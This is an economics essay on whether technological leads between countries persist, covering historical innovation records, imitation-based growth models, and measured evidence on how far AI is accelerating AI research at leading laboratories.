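Imam and Temple found that the mean time to leave the bottom group was 38 years before 1995 and 56 years afterwards. The difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the group became easier to leave while poor countries were gaining on average. Both results can hold because, as Patel and colleagues found, middle-income countries had outgrown both richer and poorer ones since the mid-1980s.

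### Five centuries of inventions

Income and productivity mostly reflect how well countries use technology. A record of which countries invent it is more direct evidence of whether a lead in research can last. In *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) built such a record by having language models search English-language Wikipedia for technological innovations and note when and where each first worked. The record contains 54,079 innovations and ends in 1999. English sources might favour English-speaking countries, so they compared their counts with patents. They found no general bias of that kind, although the United States had more Wikipedia innovations per patent than Britain, France or Germany.

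Research has been far more concentrated than income. For the last three centuries, one or two countries with less than a tenth of the world's people have produced half of its innovations. Britain's share reached about half around 1800 and had fallen below a tenth by 1990. The United States overtook Britain around 1890, and its share was about seven-tenths by 1990.

Leads like these last for generations. Buera and colleagues estimate that whatever makes a country unusually productive in research carries over almost completely from one decade to the next. Britain lost first place as its innovations per person roughly levelled off while America's kept rising.

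So far, a long lead in research has not kept follower countries poor. Australia, Canada and Belgium got rich without ever producing many innovations per person. Japan's income per person grew about elevenfold in the second half of the twentieth century, and China's about sixfold, though both produced modest numbers of inventions of their own.

Buera and colleagues tested whether the leading innovator's inventions help other countries. They compared each country's growth over the next ten years with the number of recent innovations by that country and by the leader, controlling for the country's current income and recent growth. Growth was higher after either the country or the leader had innovated more. Before 1900, a country's growth was more strongly linked to its own innovations than to the leader's. In the twentieth century, the link with the leader's innovations grew stronger and the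 link with the country's own grew weaker. The link with the leader's innovations was weaker for the poorest quarter of countries than for the richest quarter.

These are correlations, and a worldwide boom could raise both invention in the leading country and growth everywhere else. They do fit the other evidence that technology spread widely but reached the poorest countries least.

To estimate how much this uneven spread matters, Buera and colleagues fitted a model to 63 countries from 1500 to 1999. In the model, a foreign idea that the United States cannot yet use has a 91 per cent chance of becoming usable there within a decade. For the most isolated countries the chance is less than a tenth of that. Ideas reach a country's researchers more slowly than they reach its businesses, so it is easier to use a foreign technology than to build on it.

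By 1900, unequal access to ideas accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the variation in income per person between countries. If every country could use every idea at full speed, the typical country's income in 1990 would have been about 2.6 times as high. Uganda's and Zambia's would have been more than 20 times as high, and America's only 1 per cent higher.

Those figures are too neat to take literally, because the model assumes that each country's access to foreign ideas stayed the same for five hundred years, an assumption Buera and colleagues themselves call "clearly restrictive". Meiji Japan, for example, changed its access within a few decades through dictionaries and translations.

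### When the frontier speeds up

Most of these estimates come from a period when the leading economy grew very steadily. Pritchett notes that a trend line fitted to American incomes between 1870 and 1929 predicts income in 1994 to within 10 per cent. A convergence rate of 0.4 or 0.7 per cent therefore describes how followers did against a leader growing at around 2 per cent a year, and we can't infer from it how they would do against a leader growing at 18 per cent.

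Poor countries' advantage in growth has been small, at 0.65 percentage points a year in the 2010s. If AI raised annual growth by one percentage point more in rich countries than in poor ones, incomes would diverge again. That would not require anything close to full automation. Some of the extra growth would probably spread, as the benefits of the leader's innovations did in the twentieth century, but the poorest countries would have the least reason to expect it.

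The five-century record also includes one great acceleration, the industrial revolution. Buera and colleagues find that the spread of incomes between countries, measured by the standard deviation of their logarithms, doubled between about 1700 and 1990. They argue that new ideas arrived faster but still took time to cross borders, so follower countries were missing more of them at any moment. In their model, permanently faster innovation raises inequality between countries to a new level, where it stabilizes. History therefore gives some support to the expectation that faster progress would widen gaps, but much less to the idea that the gaps would widen forever.

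People did the research in all five centuries, though, so the cross-country data can't show what would happen if AI systems did it instead. Research leads might last even longer, or followers might end them sooner by copying the systems.

The record suggests that if AI began to produce a lasting divergence, the leader would innovate more and growth in other countries would no longer follow. But Buera and colleagues had to look as far as ten years ahead to measure that link, so economists might need a decade or more of data to see that it had ended.

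## Growth models of imitation: when a follower keeps pace

Economists need a model of how copying works to work out how followers would fare behind a leader growing much faster than the usual 2 per cent a year. There are several such models, and they give different answers about whether a follower always ends up growing as fast as the leader.

### Copying a share of the distance

Most of these models derive from Nelson and Phelps (1966), *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. Nelson and Phelps started from the example of American farmers. Better-educated farmers adopted new methods earlier because they could judge the advice in farm journals for themselves, while less educated farmers sensibly waited to see whether a method worked for their friends. Nelson and Phelps suggested that education also speeds the spread of technology in the rest of the economy, and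 they proposed two models of how this could work.

In their simpler model, an economy always uses the technology that was new a fixed number of years ago, and education shortens the delay. They found this unsatisfactory because they thought the delay should depend on how much businesses could earn by adopting newer techniques. In their preferred model, a follower's technology advances each year by a fixed share, *c*, of its distance from the frontier, and education raises *c*.

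Suppose the frontier stands at 100 and *c* is 5 per cent, so a follower gains 5 per cent of its distance to the frontier each year. A follower at 50 gains 2.5, so it grows by 5 per cent. A follower at 80 gains only 1, so it grows by 1.25 per cent. If the frontier is growing at 2 per cent a year, the country at 50 is catching up and the country at 80 is falling behind. Both end up at about 71 per cent of the frontier, where 5 per cent of the remaining distance is just enough for 2 per cent growth.

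In Nelson and Phelps's model, the follower does no research. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) presents a version in which it does. Let *d* be the leader's growth rate minus the growth rate that the follower gets from its own research. To keep pace, the follower has to make up this difference by copying. If the follower's level is a share *B* of the leader's, copying adds *c*(1 − *B*)/*B* to its growth rate, where *c* sets the speed of copying. *B* stays constant when this equals *d*, which gives *B* = *c*/(*c* + *d*).

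If *d* rises from 2 to 20 per cent, the follower settles at 20 per cent of the frontier's level instead of 71 per cent. The gap is much larger, but it still stops growing, because however large *d* is, copying offsets it once the follower is far enough behind.

When the leader grows faster, the follower's relative level falls but its time lag shrinks. A follower that does no research reaches 71 per cent of the leader's level if the leader grows at 2 per cent, which puts it about 17 years behind. If the leader grows at 20 per cent, the follower reaches only 20 per cent of the leader's level but is about nine years behind, because it copies faster when there is more to copy. In Nelson and Phelps's simpler model, the lag would have stayed at 17 years, and the leader's level would have ended up 22 times the follower's instead of five times.

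The follower's final position depends only on the ratio of *d* to *c*. If the frontier sped up tenfold, the follower would stay at 71 per cent as long as copying also sped up tenfold or its own research sped up enough to keep *d* at 2 per cent. A faster frontier widens the gap only if the follower's copying and research don't speed up enough to offset it.

### When distance makes copying harder

Nelson and Phelps's model predicts implausibly fast growth for a country that is very far behind. With *c* at 5 per cent, a country at one-hundredth of the frontier would grow by nearly 500 per cent a year through copying alone.

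Benhabib and Spiegel compare it with a model they call logistic, in which copying gets harder the further behind the follower is. One possible reason is that the leader's technology no longer suits the follower's conditions, for instance because it needs far more machinery per worker than the follower has. In the logistic model, copying adds *c*(1 − *B*) to the follower's growth. Unlike the earlier formula, this one does not divide by *B*, so copying can never add more than *c*, even for a country with everything still to copy.

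The follower's level now settles at a share 1 − *d*/*c* of the leader's if *c* is larger than *d*. Otherwise, copying can't make up the difference however far behind the follower is, and the share falls towards zero.

| Growth that copying must make up (*d*) | Final level, Nelson–Phelps | Final level, logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 71% | 60% |
| 4% | 56% | 20% |
| 5% | 50% | Falls towards zero |
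| 20% | 20% | Falls towards zero |

*Both models with* c *at 5 per cent.*

When the frontier grows at 2 per cent, the two models give similar results. At 20 per cent, the gap between leader and follower stabilises in one model but widens without limit in the other. Whether faster frontier growth makes a stable gap widen forever therefore depends on how well countries can copy when they are far behind.

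The difference would take years to show. Suppose two followers do no research and start at their resting levels, 71 per cent for the Nelson–Phelps follower and 60 per cent for the logistic one, and the leader's growth then jumps from 2 to 20 per cent a year. After five years they are at 36 and 28 per cent respectively. After twenty years the Nelson–Phelps follower has settled at about 20 per cent, while the logistic follower is at 3 per cent and still falling.

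People in the logistic country would still be getting richer, and its growth would rise from 2 per cent to nearly 5. But by then it would be falling about nine months further behind the leader every year, so both its lag in years and the income gap would be growing.

Benhabib and Spiegel trace the disagreement between the models to the cost of copying. They adapt a 1997 model by Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin in which a poor country pays for each technology it imitates, and pays more as it runs out of easy ones. If the cost falls towards zero as a country falls further behind, the country always ends up growing as fast as the leader. If copying a technology always has some minimum cost, however many are left to copy, a country with too little education may never keep up. In AI, copying software may be closer to the first case and building chip factories closer to the second.

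### Three groups of countries

Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes (2004), in *R&D, Implementation and Stagnation*, explain why copying might get harder the further a country falls behind. They treat copying as a form of innovation, because a firm has to adapt a foreign technique to local conditions and much of the necessary knowledge was never written down. That takes skill, which a lagging country has trouble producing because its teachers know less about modern methods and its laboratories are out of date. Meanwhile the frontier gets more complex, so adopting the newest technology takes more and more skill. Falling behind therefore reduces a country's absorptive capacity, which makes it fall further behind.

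The result closely resembles the logistic model. Each country has a maximum growth rate it can reach by adopting technology. This maximum depends on the country's schooling, its policies and how well it rewards saving and innovation. If the frontier grows more slowly than this maximum, the country eventually keeps pace. If the frontier grows faster, the country's growth approaches its maximum and the gap widens forever.

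Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes use the model to explain the Great Divergence. They suppose that all countries once grew at the same rate, and that organised research, of the kind done in Edison's laboratory, then provided a more productive way to innovate. Only countries above a minimum level of skill could use it, and that minimum rose with the frontier. The countries that qualified grew faster, and so did the frontier.

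The rest kept adapting technology by older, more practical methods, which Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes call implementation. How they fared depended on their maximum growth rate. In the model, if frontier growth rose from 2 to 4 per cent a year, a country with a maximum of 5 per cent would fall from 61 to 21 per cent of the frontier and stay there. A country with a maximum of 3 per cent would fall from 34 per cent towards zero, even though its growth rose from 2 per cent to nearly 3. Economists call such groups convergence clubs, because countries converge within a group but not between groups.

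In the model, a follower also has limited time to catch up. A country just below the minimum skill level can join the research group if it improves its schools quickly. If it waits, it may fall so far behind that even schools and policies identical to the leader's are no longer enough, and it has to do better than the leader for a time. Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes leave open whether a poor country could manage that on its own. If it couldn't, its gap would be irreversible.

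The economist Robert Lucas gave a more hopeful account in 2000. He thought countries had simply started modern growth at different dates, and that all of them would eventually grow in parallel. Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes object that a divergence lasting two centuries is hard to call temporary, and that Lucas doesn't explain why the late starters failed to benefit from technology transfer sooner.

Lucas's view has held up fairly well, since poor countries on average gained on rich ones after 2000. South Korea also casts doubt on the idea of a deadline, because it built up its research institutes about ninety years after Edison opened his laboratory. Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes can reply that opportunities reopen when a new technology that requires different skills becomes dominant. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because any country's success or failure at catching up can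 be explained by saying it took or missed such an opportunity.

Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes's mechanism is still the closest thing in growth theory to the worry that AI could give one country a permanent lead. A new research method makes the technological frontier advance faster, only some countries can use it, and the faster advance weakens the other countries' ability to copy. The model leaves out capital flows and trade in goods. Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes expect that capital would flow towards the leaders and make the problem worse.

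### From copying to inventing

In both models, copying helps a country less as it catches up, which fits South Korea's experience. With *c* at 5 per cent, a follower at 90 per cent of the frontier gets only about half a percentage point of growth a year from copying in either model, and the rest has to come from its own research.

Benhabib and Spiegel work out roughly when a country should move its skilled people from copying to research. In the simplest Nelson–Phelps case, where these people are equally good at both, all of them should copy until the country reaches half the leader's level and do research after that.

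The switch is harder in practice because the two activities suit different kinds of firm. *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth* (Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti, 2002) models an economy in which choosing the most able managers matters more for innovation than for adopting existing technology. Far from the frontier, a country can do well by investing as much as possible and relying on established firms, even if some of their managers are mediocre. Investment subsidies and limits on competition may help at this stage. Near the frontier, the same policies hold the country back because it needs to replace weak managers and firms.

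Some countries never make the switch, and in the model they never reach the frontier. The firms that gained from the old policies have the money to bribe politicians to keep those policies. South Korea avoided this trap, but another follower that has grown quickly by copying may get stuck partway. Its early growth rate is a poor guide to whether it will.

In *Mapping the Two Faces of R&D*, Griffith, Redding and van Reenen (2004) studied productivity growth in the same industries across twelve rich countries and found that research and development helped industries both make new discoveries and catch up with the leading country. Education also mattered a great deal, while trade had only a small effect, so importing advanced products seems to be a poor substitute for having people who understand how they work.

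If research both produces discoveries and helps a country understand other people's, it improves a follower's position in two ways. In the logistic model, a follower with *c* at 5 per cent and *d* at 4 per cent settles at 20 per cent of the frontier. If more research raises *c* to 6 per cent and lowers *d* to 3 per cent, the follower settles at 50 per cent. A country that closes its laboratories because it can buy the results from abroad loses its own discoveries and some of its ability to understand other people's, so *c* falls, *d* rises and it settles further behind the frontier.

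This finding may not extend to countries that are far behind. Lehto, Böckerman and Huovari (2011) compared individual plants with the most productive plants in their industry. The further behind a plant was, the less its own research raised its productivity and the more other firms' research did. A plant far behind may therefore gain more from being near firms that do research than from doing its own. The twelve countries that Griffith and her colleagues studied were already rich, so their results are weak evidence of what a laboratory would do for a country like Niger.

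### Which model fits the past

Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two forms of copying against data on productivity growth in 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. They used one equation for both, in which a number, *s*, equals 1 in the logistic model and −1 in the Nelson–Phelps model. If *s* is above zero, a country can fall behind forever.

The main estimates of *s* were 2.3 and 3.2, depending on whether the model allowed for some growth common to all countries. Their margins of error included 1 but not −1, and they ruled out zero only by a looser statistical standard than usual. Measuring schooling as an average over the whole period, instead of in 1960, gave an *s* close to 1, but that estimate did not rule out zero even by the looser standard. The data are fairly clear evidence against the original Nelson–Phelps model, but weaker evidence that a country can be left behind without limit.

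The estimates also imply a minimum level of education for catching up. Under the preferred estimate, a country's adults needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 for its productivity to grow faster than America's. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind the United States over the next 35 years. In the full sample of 84 countries, 49 gained on the United States.

This record is striking, but it isn't a forecast, because Benhabib and Spiegel worked out the line from the same growth figures. The five exceptions were Botswana, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Syria, three of which were among the most populous countries on the list. By 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below the line, which had risen slightly to 1.95 years because Americans had more schooling too. Primary schools had made a seemingly permanent gap escapable for most of the 27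 countries within a generation.

Stoellinger also sorted countries by education and found two thresholds instead of one, which gave three groups like Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes's. Being behind the frontier raised growth most in the middle group, whose members could absorb foreign technology but were not leading innovators. This also fits poorly with the idea that the countries furthest behind have the most to gain from copying.

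The 5 per cent used for *c* above is high by these standards. Benhabib and Spiegel estimate that copying could add at most about 1 to 2 percentage points a year to productivity growth in a country whose adults average five years of schooling. A frontier growing far more slowly than 20 per cent a year could still outrun such a country. But some countries have done much better than the average. South Korea's productivity grew about 2.5 percentage points a year faster than America's over the whole 35 years.

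Many economists still start by assuming that copying eventually keeps all countries growing at the same rate. In *Technology and Economic Development*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026) build a model for other researchers to use. In it, firms pay to adopt technology from the frontier, and a country with weak schools or insecure property rights ends up poorer than the leader but grows as fast. They argue that if the country kept growing more slowly, it would fall so far behind that adopting new technology would cost almost nothing, and its growth would recover. They also note that the distribution of income between countries has been largely stable since the 1950s.

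Even in this model, a follower settles further behind if the frontier grows faster. With Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson's illustrative numbers, a follower settles at 55 per cent of the frontier when the frontier grows at 1.5 per cent a year. At 20 per cent a year, the same formula gives 8 per cent. They also sketch a version with a threshold, below which countries absorb technology much less efficiently and may keep falling behind. They warn that AI designed for rich economies may not suit poorer ones, which would slow its adoption and widen the gap.

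Historical data are unlikely to show which model is right, because the frontier has moved slowly. American productivity grew by about 1.5 per cent a year in Benhabib and Spiegel's data. With *c* at 5 per cent and *d* at 1.5 per cent, the follower is at 77 per cent of the frontier in the Nelson–Phelps model and 70 per cent in the logistic model. Differences in government, geography or luck could easily hide that seven-point gap. The models' predictions differ clearly only for countries with very little education, and those countries also had many other problems.

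All the final positions above also assume that the frontier grows at a steady rate. If its growth kept accelerating and the follower's research did not, *d* would rise without limit. Unless copying accelerated too, *c*/(*c* + *d*) would then fall towards zero, and the gap would keep widening even in the Nelson–Phelps model.

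## AI research that speeds itself up: the condition and its measured strength

Growth at the frontier keeps accelerating only if each discovery makes the next ones come faster. In a 1995 paper, the economist Charles Jones gave the standard account of when this happens. In his model, the pace of discovery depends on how many people do research and how much they already know. Existing knowledge can speed up discovery because researchers build on earlier results, but it can also slow it down because earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

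*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to AI. It replaces knowledge in general with algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when training an AI system to a given level of ability takes less compute. If a new method reaches last year's level with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell 700-fold between its release in 2019 and 2026.

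### When progress feeds on itself

An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 per cent and everything else stays fixed. The relevant elasticity here measures how yearly progress responds to the progress already made. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles while the number of researchers stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, researchers add about 1.4 times as much each year as before, but to a base twice as large, so the growth rate falls by about 30 per cent. With an elasticity of 1, the growth rate doesn't change. With an elasticity of 1.2, it rises by about 15 per cent, and it rises again at the next doubling.

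If this elasticity is above one, progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds researchers or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. Economists who measured it in industries from farming to semiconductors found it well below one. Growth in those industries stayed steady only because companies and governments kept adding researchers. Studies of software and AI algorithms have also put it below one, but they leave out what AI contributes to its own research.

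That contribution creates a second route from old discoveries to new ones. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI does more of the work of finding better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and it adds to the direct effect:

total elasticity = direct effect of existing algorithms on new discoveries + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on new discoveries)

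Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms directly raises the flow of discoveries by 0.4 per cent and also makes AI 2 per cent more capable. If each 1 per cent of capability raises the flow by another 0.2 per cent, the total increase is 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent. This is less than 1 per cent, so growth slows unless someone adds more resources. If AI becomes more useful in research and the 0.2 rises to 0.35, the total is 1.1 per cent and progress accelerates without added resources.

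The dominance doctrine depends on a total above one, which full automation doesn't guarantee. A laboratory staffed entirely by machines could still slow down if each discovery makes the next one much harder, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. AI that helps human researchers enough can also raise the total above one, so full automation isn't necessary either.

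### A threshold of 15 per cent

To test the condition against data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three terms whose product must exceed one. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | Growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by growth of research effort | About 1 |
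| Usefulness of AI in research | Rise in research effort for each extra index point | Unknown; must exceed about 15% |
| Return to algorithms | Index points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises about 2.7-fold | About 6.5 |

The return to research is about one because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and chips of the leading laboratories. The estimate of the return to algorithms uses Epoch's data on how scores rise with training compute, and assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

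The 15 per cent figure comes from following the effects of one doubling in algorithmic efficiency. That doubling raises the next model's score by about 4.5 points. If each point increases research effort, counting both people and machines, by about 15 per cent, then 4.5 points roughly double it. With a return to research of one, doubling the effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency again, so the loop sustains itself.

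Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each point has raised engineers' output. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that time, studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI multiplied their output by about four. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

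The fourfold figure is the staff's estimate and is probably too high. It also covers only labour, and research needs chips too. If labour counts for half of research effort, quadrupling labour only doubles the effort, and the return per point falls from 9 per cent to about 4. But this is an average over 16 points. The latest points were almost certainly worth more than the first ones, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising.

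The threshold is just as uncertain. One estimate is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year across the whole training process, instead of threefold. With research effort still tripling, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent figure would already exceed. Faster growth in effort would push the threshold back up. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that the loop falls short of the threshold, but different estimates could reverse that conclusion.

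A loop below the threshold can still greatly speed up research. At 9 per cent a point, each round of improvement produces another a little over half as large, and the rounds add up to more than twice the original improvement. Progress would rise to more than twice its pace without the loop and then stay at that pace.

### Where the loop could break

These elasticities are not constants. If AI multiplies one ingredient of research and another stays scarce, the scarce one increasingly sets the pace.

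Human judgement may be one such ingredient. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), people are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Anthropic argues that this need not hold progress back much, because most progress comes from the routine work of making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if AI never learns good judgement, each researcher can direct far more work than before. That is a good argument for a large speed-up but a weaker one for a self-sustaining speed-up, because the number of people who can direct the work well would still have to grow.

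Of the inputs to AI research, compute matters most in a contest between countries. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and the rest on final training runs. A laboratory with a million automated researchers and few chips would have a long queue of untested ideas. Economists have tried to estimate how easily extra labour can replace experiments but have not found a clear answer.

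Better algorithms may also require larger training runs to be useful. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that recent algorithmic progress had helped large runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. In this formula, once algorithmic efficiency exceeds training compute, further algorithmic improvements add nothing. However, they note that developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips every year, and that a developer short of chips might find different ones.

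Data could run short too, particularly for skills that are hard to practise in a simulation. Local opposition can also keep compute scarce. In the three years to mid-2026, American developers cancelled $85 billion worth of data-centre projects.

Alternatively, AI progress may speed up in only some areas. AI systems learn fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in speeding up code or proving theorems. Those skills may be enough to improve algorithms but not to run a hospital or a building site. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and think it more likely in the near term than a broad one. A country could then pull far ahead in AI research while its income grew at nearly the old rate.

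An acceleration can also stop partway. Suppose training a model has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only the second. Making that stage ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45 per cent. Making it a million times cheaper cuts the total by almost 50 per cent, which is the limit. Progress then stalls until someone improves the first stage.

Some experimental evidence supports this pattern. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Spending more on human researchers kept producing improvements for longer.

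### What the laboratories have measured

Anthropic has published the most about its own use of AI. Its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much such an increase in code would raise a researcher's total output. Assuming the code was as good as before, he found that output more than doubled in every model he tried, though some colleagues disagree with him.

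The fourfold estimate comes from a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026. Surveys like this are weak evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. METR's experiment in early 2025 found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI.

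A follow-up experiment had a different problem (METR, 2026). It required developers to do some tasks without AI, so they left out tasks they didn't want to do that way. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most.

Tests on research tasks avoid the surveys' problem, but the results depend heavily on the task. When Anthropic asks its Claude models to make the training code for a small AI run as fast as possible, the average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-fold speed-up. Anthropic also took 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice and asked its models what to do next. Its best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 51 per cent of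 the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Because the test included only poor choices, it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers in general.

On OpenAI's internal index of how well its models can take part in AI research, GPT-5.5 scored 41.7 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 per cent. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improving AI, notes that OpenAI has not published the full tasks or how it weights them. The newer score therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 57.9 per cent of the research.

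A harder public test gives much lower scores. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks from about 60 AI researchers. The agent starts each task from a working baseline, and its score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closes. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of 13 models, averaged 29.7 per cent. On pre-training, the stage that gives a model most of its general knowledge, no model averaged more than 6.2 per cent. Scoring against perfection makes these numbers look low, and the benchmark has no human score for comparison. Even so, the contrast with the 52-fold speed-up is consistent with a narrow acceleration.

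### Twice as fast

In a November 2026 study, METR tried to measure the speed of a whole laboratory, Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

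The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when every developer's models are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

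The public can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Those are among the numbers that Cunningham and colleagues need for their condition. METR took no payment for the work, but Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and so had a commercial reason to welcome a high figure.

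Anthropic's earlier public statements were more modest. In August 2026 it said in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

Some of the acceleration has causes other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. These models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A better training method can produce that pattern without AI doing the research. METR also thinks other factors influenced the acceleration in late 2025, before AI became the main cause.

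If AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much by working backwards from METR's result. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the chips for experiments are fixed, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Discoveries also get harder as they accumulate, so Cotra guesses that the productivity gain needed by now is about tenfold.

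Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold. The agreement with Cotra's estimate is weaker evidence than it seems, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and each step of her argument allows a wide range. Her reasoning also implies that the feedback loop is weakened, since a tenfold gain in labour only doubles progress.

The forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) go much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculating that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. They all now think an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029.

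A loop at 9 per cent a point would eventually about double the pace on its own, so a doubled pace does not show that the loop has become self-sustaining. To tell whether it has, researchers need to know whether the pace keeps rising when the numbers of people and chips do not. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds that a loop that has only just crossed the threshold looks like ordinary acceleration at first, so the absence of an explosion doesn't prove that the loop is still below the threshold.

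The most direct evidence would be an improved AI that was better at making the next improvement. Huxiu describes a system called AIDE² that ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successively better versions of itself, which also did better on tasks it had not seen. Nobody has shown that the later versions were better at improving AI than the earlier ones. At Anthropic, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers saw early signs of this. The November 2026 *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute similarly reports that people still set research priorities and judge the results.

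### Two countries on the same curve

A simple example shows what would happen to a leader and a follower if the total did exceed one. Let each country's capability, *x*, grow at a rate of *kx*² per year, so that the elasticity is two, and let *k* be 0.1. The leader starts at 1 and the follower at 0.8. They do not copy each other, and neither gets more people or chips. After *t* years, a country that started at *x*₀ has a capability of 1/(1/*x*₀ − *kt*).

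| Year | Leader | Follower | Level gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 2.5 years |
| 5 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 2.5 years |
| 9 | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 | 2.5 years |
| 9.9 | 100 | 3.85 | 26 | 2.5 years |

The gap in capability grows faster and faster, but the follower stays 2.5 years behind because it retraces the leader's path. Under the formula, the leader's capability becomes infinite in year 10, which can't happen. If some physical limit stops progress at 100, the leader reaches it in year 9.9 and the follower in year 12.4, and after that they are equal.

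If the elasticity were below one, the lag would still be constant, but the ratio would shrink towards one. Acceleration alone therefore gives the leader an enormous but temporary advantage.

In practice, both countries would probably keep adding chips. This would shorten the lag, because the follower would reach each level with more resources than the leader had at that level. If research effort tripled every year in both countries, the follower in the example would reach the leader's starting level after 1.2 years instead of 2.5. It would reach the level the leader had after one year seven months later than the leader did. Copying would shorten the lag further, as in the models of imitation.

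A permanent shortage of compute changes the result. If the follower has so few chips that it advances at half the leader's pace from any given level, its *k* is 0.05.

| Capability | Leader arrives | Follower with equal compute | Follower at half the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year 0 | Year 2.5 | Year 5 |
| 2 | Year 5 | Year 7.5 | Year 15 |
| 10 | Year 9 | Year 11.5 | Year 23 |
| 100 | Year 9.9 | Year 12.4 | Year 24.8 |

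The follower at half the pace takes 5 years to reach the leader's starting point and reaches the limit almost 15 years after the leader. In year 9.9 the leader is about 76 times as capable as the follower, compared with 26 times when compute is equal. Even if the follower started level with the leader, at half the pace it would reach the limit nearly ten years later.

The follower would still catch up, unless capability depends on training compute in the extreme way that Cunningham and colleagues describe. In that case, a follower with half the leader's compute would stop at a quarter of the leader's capability. Better research could not close that gap, though more chips could.

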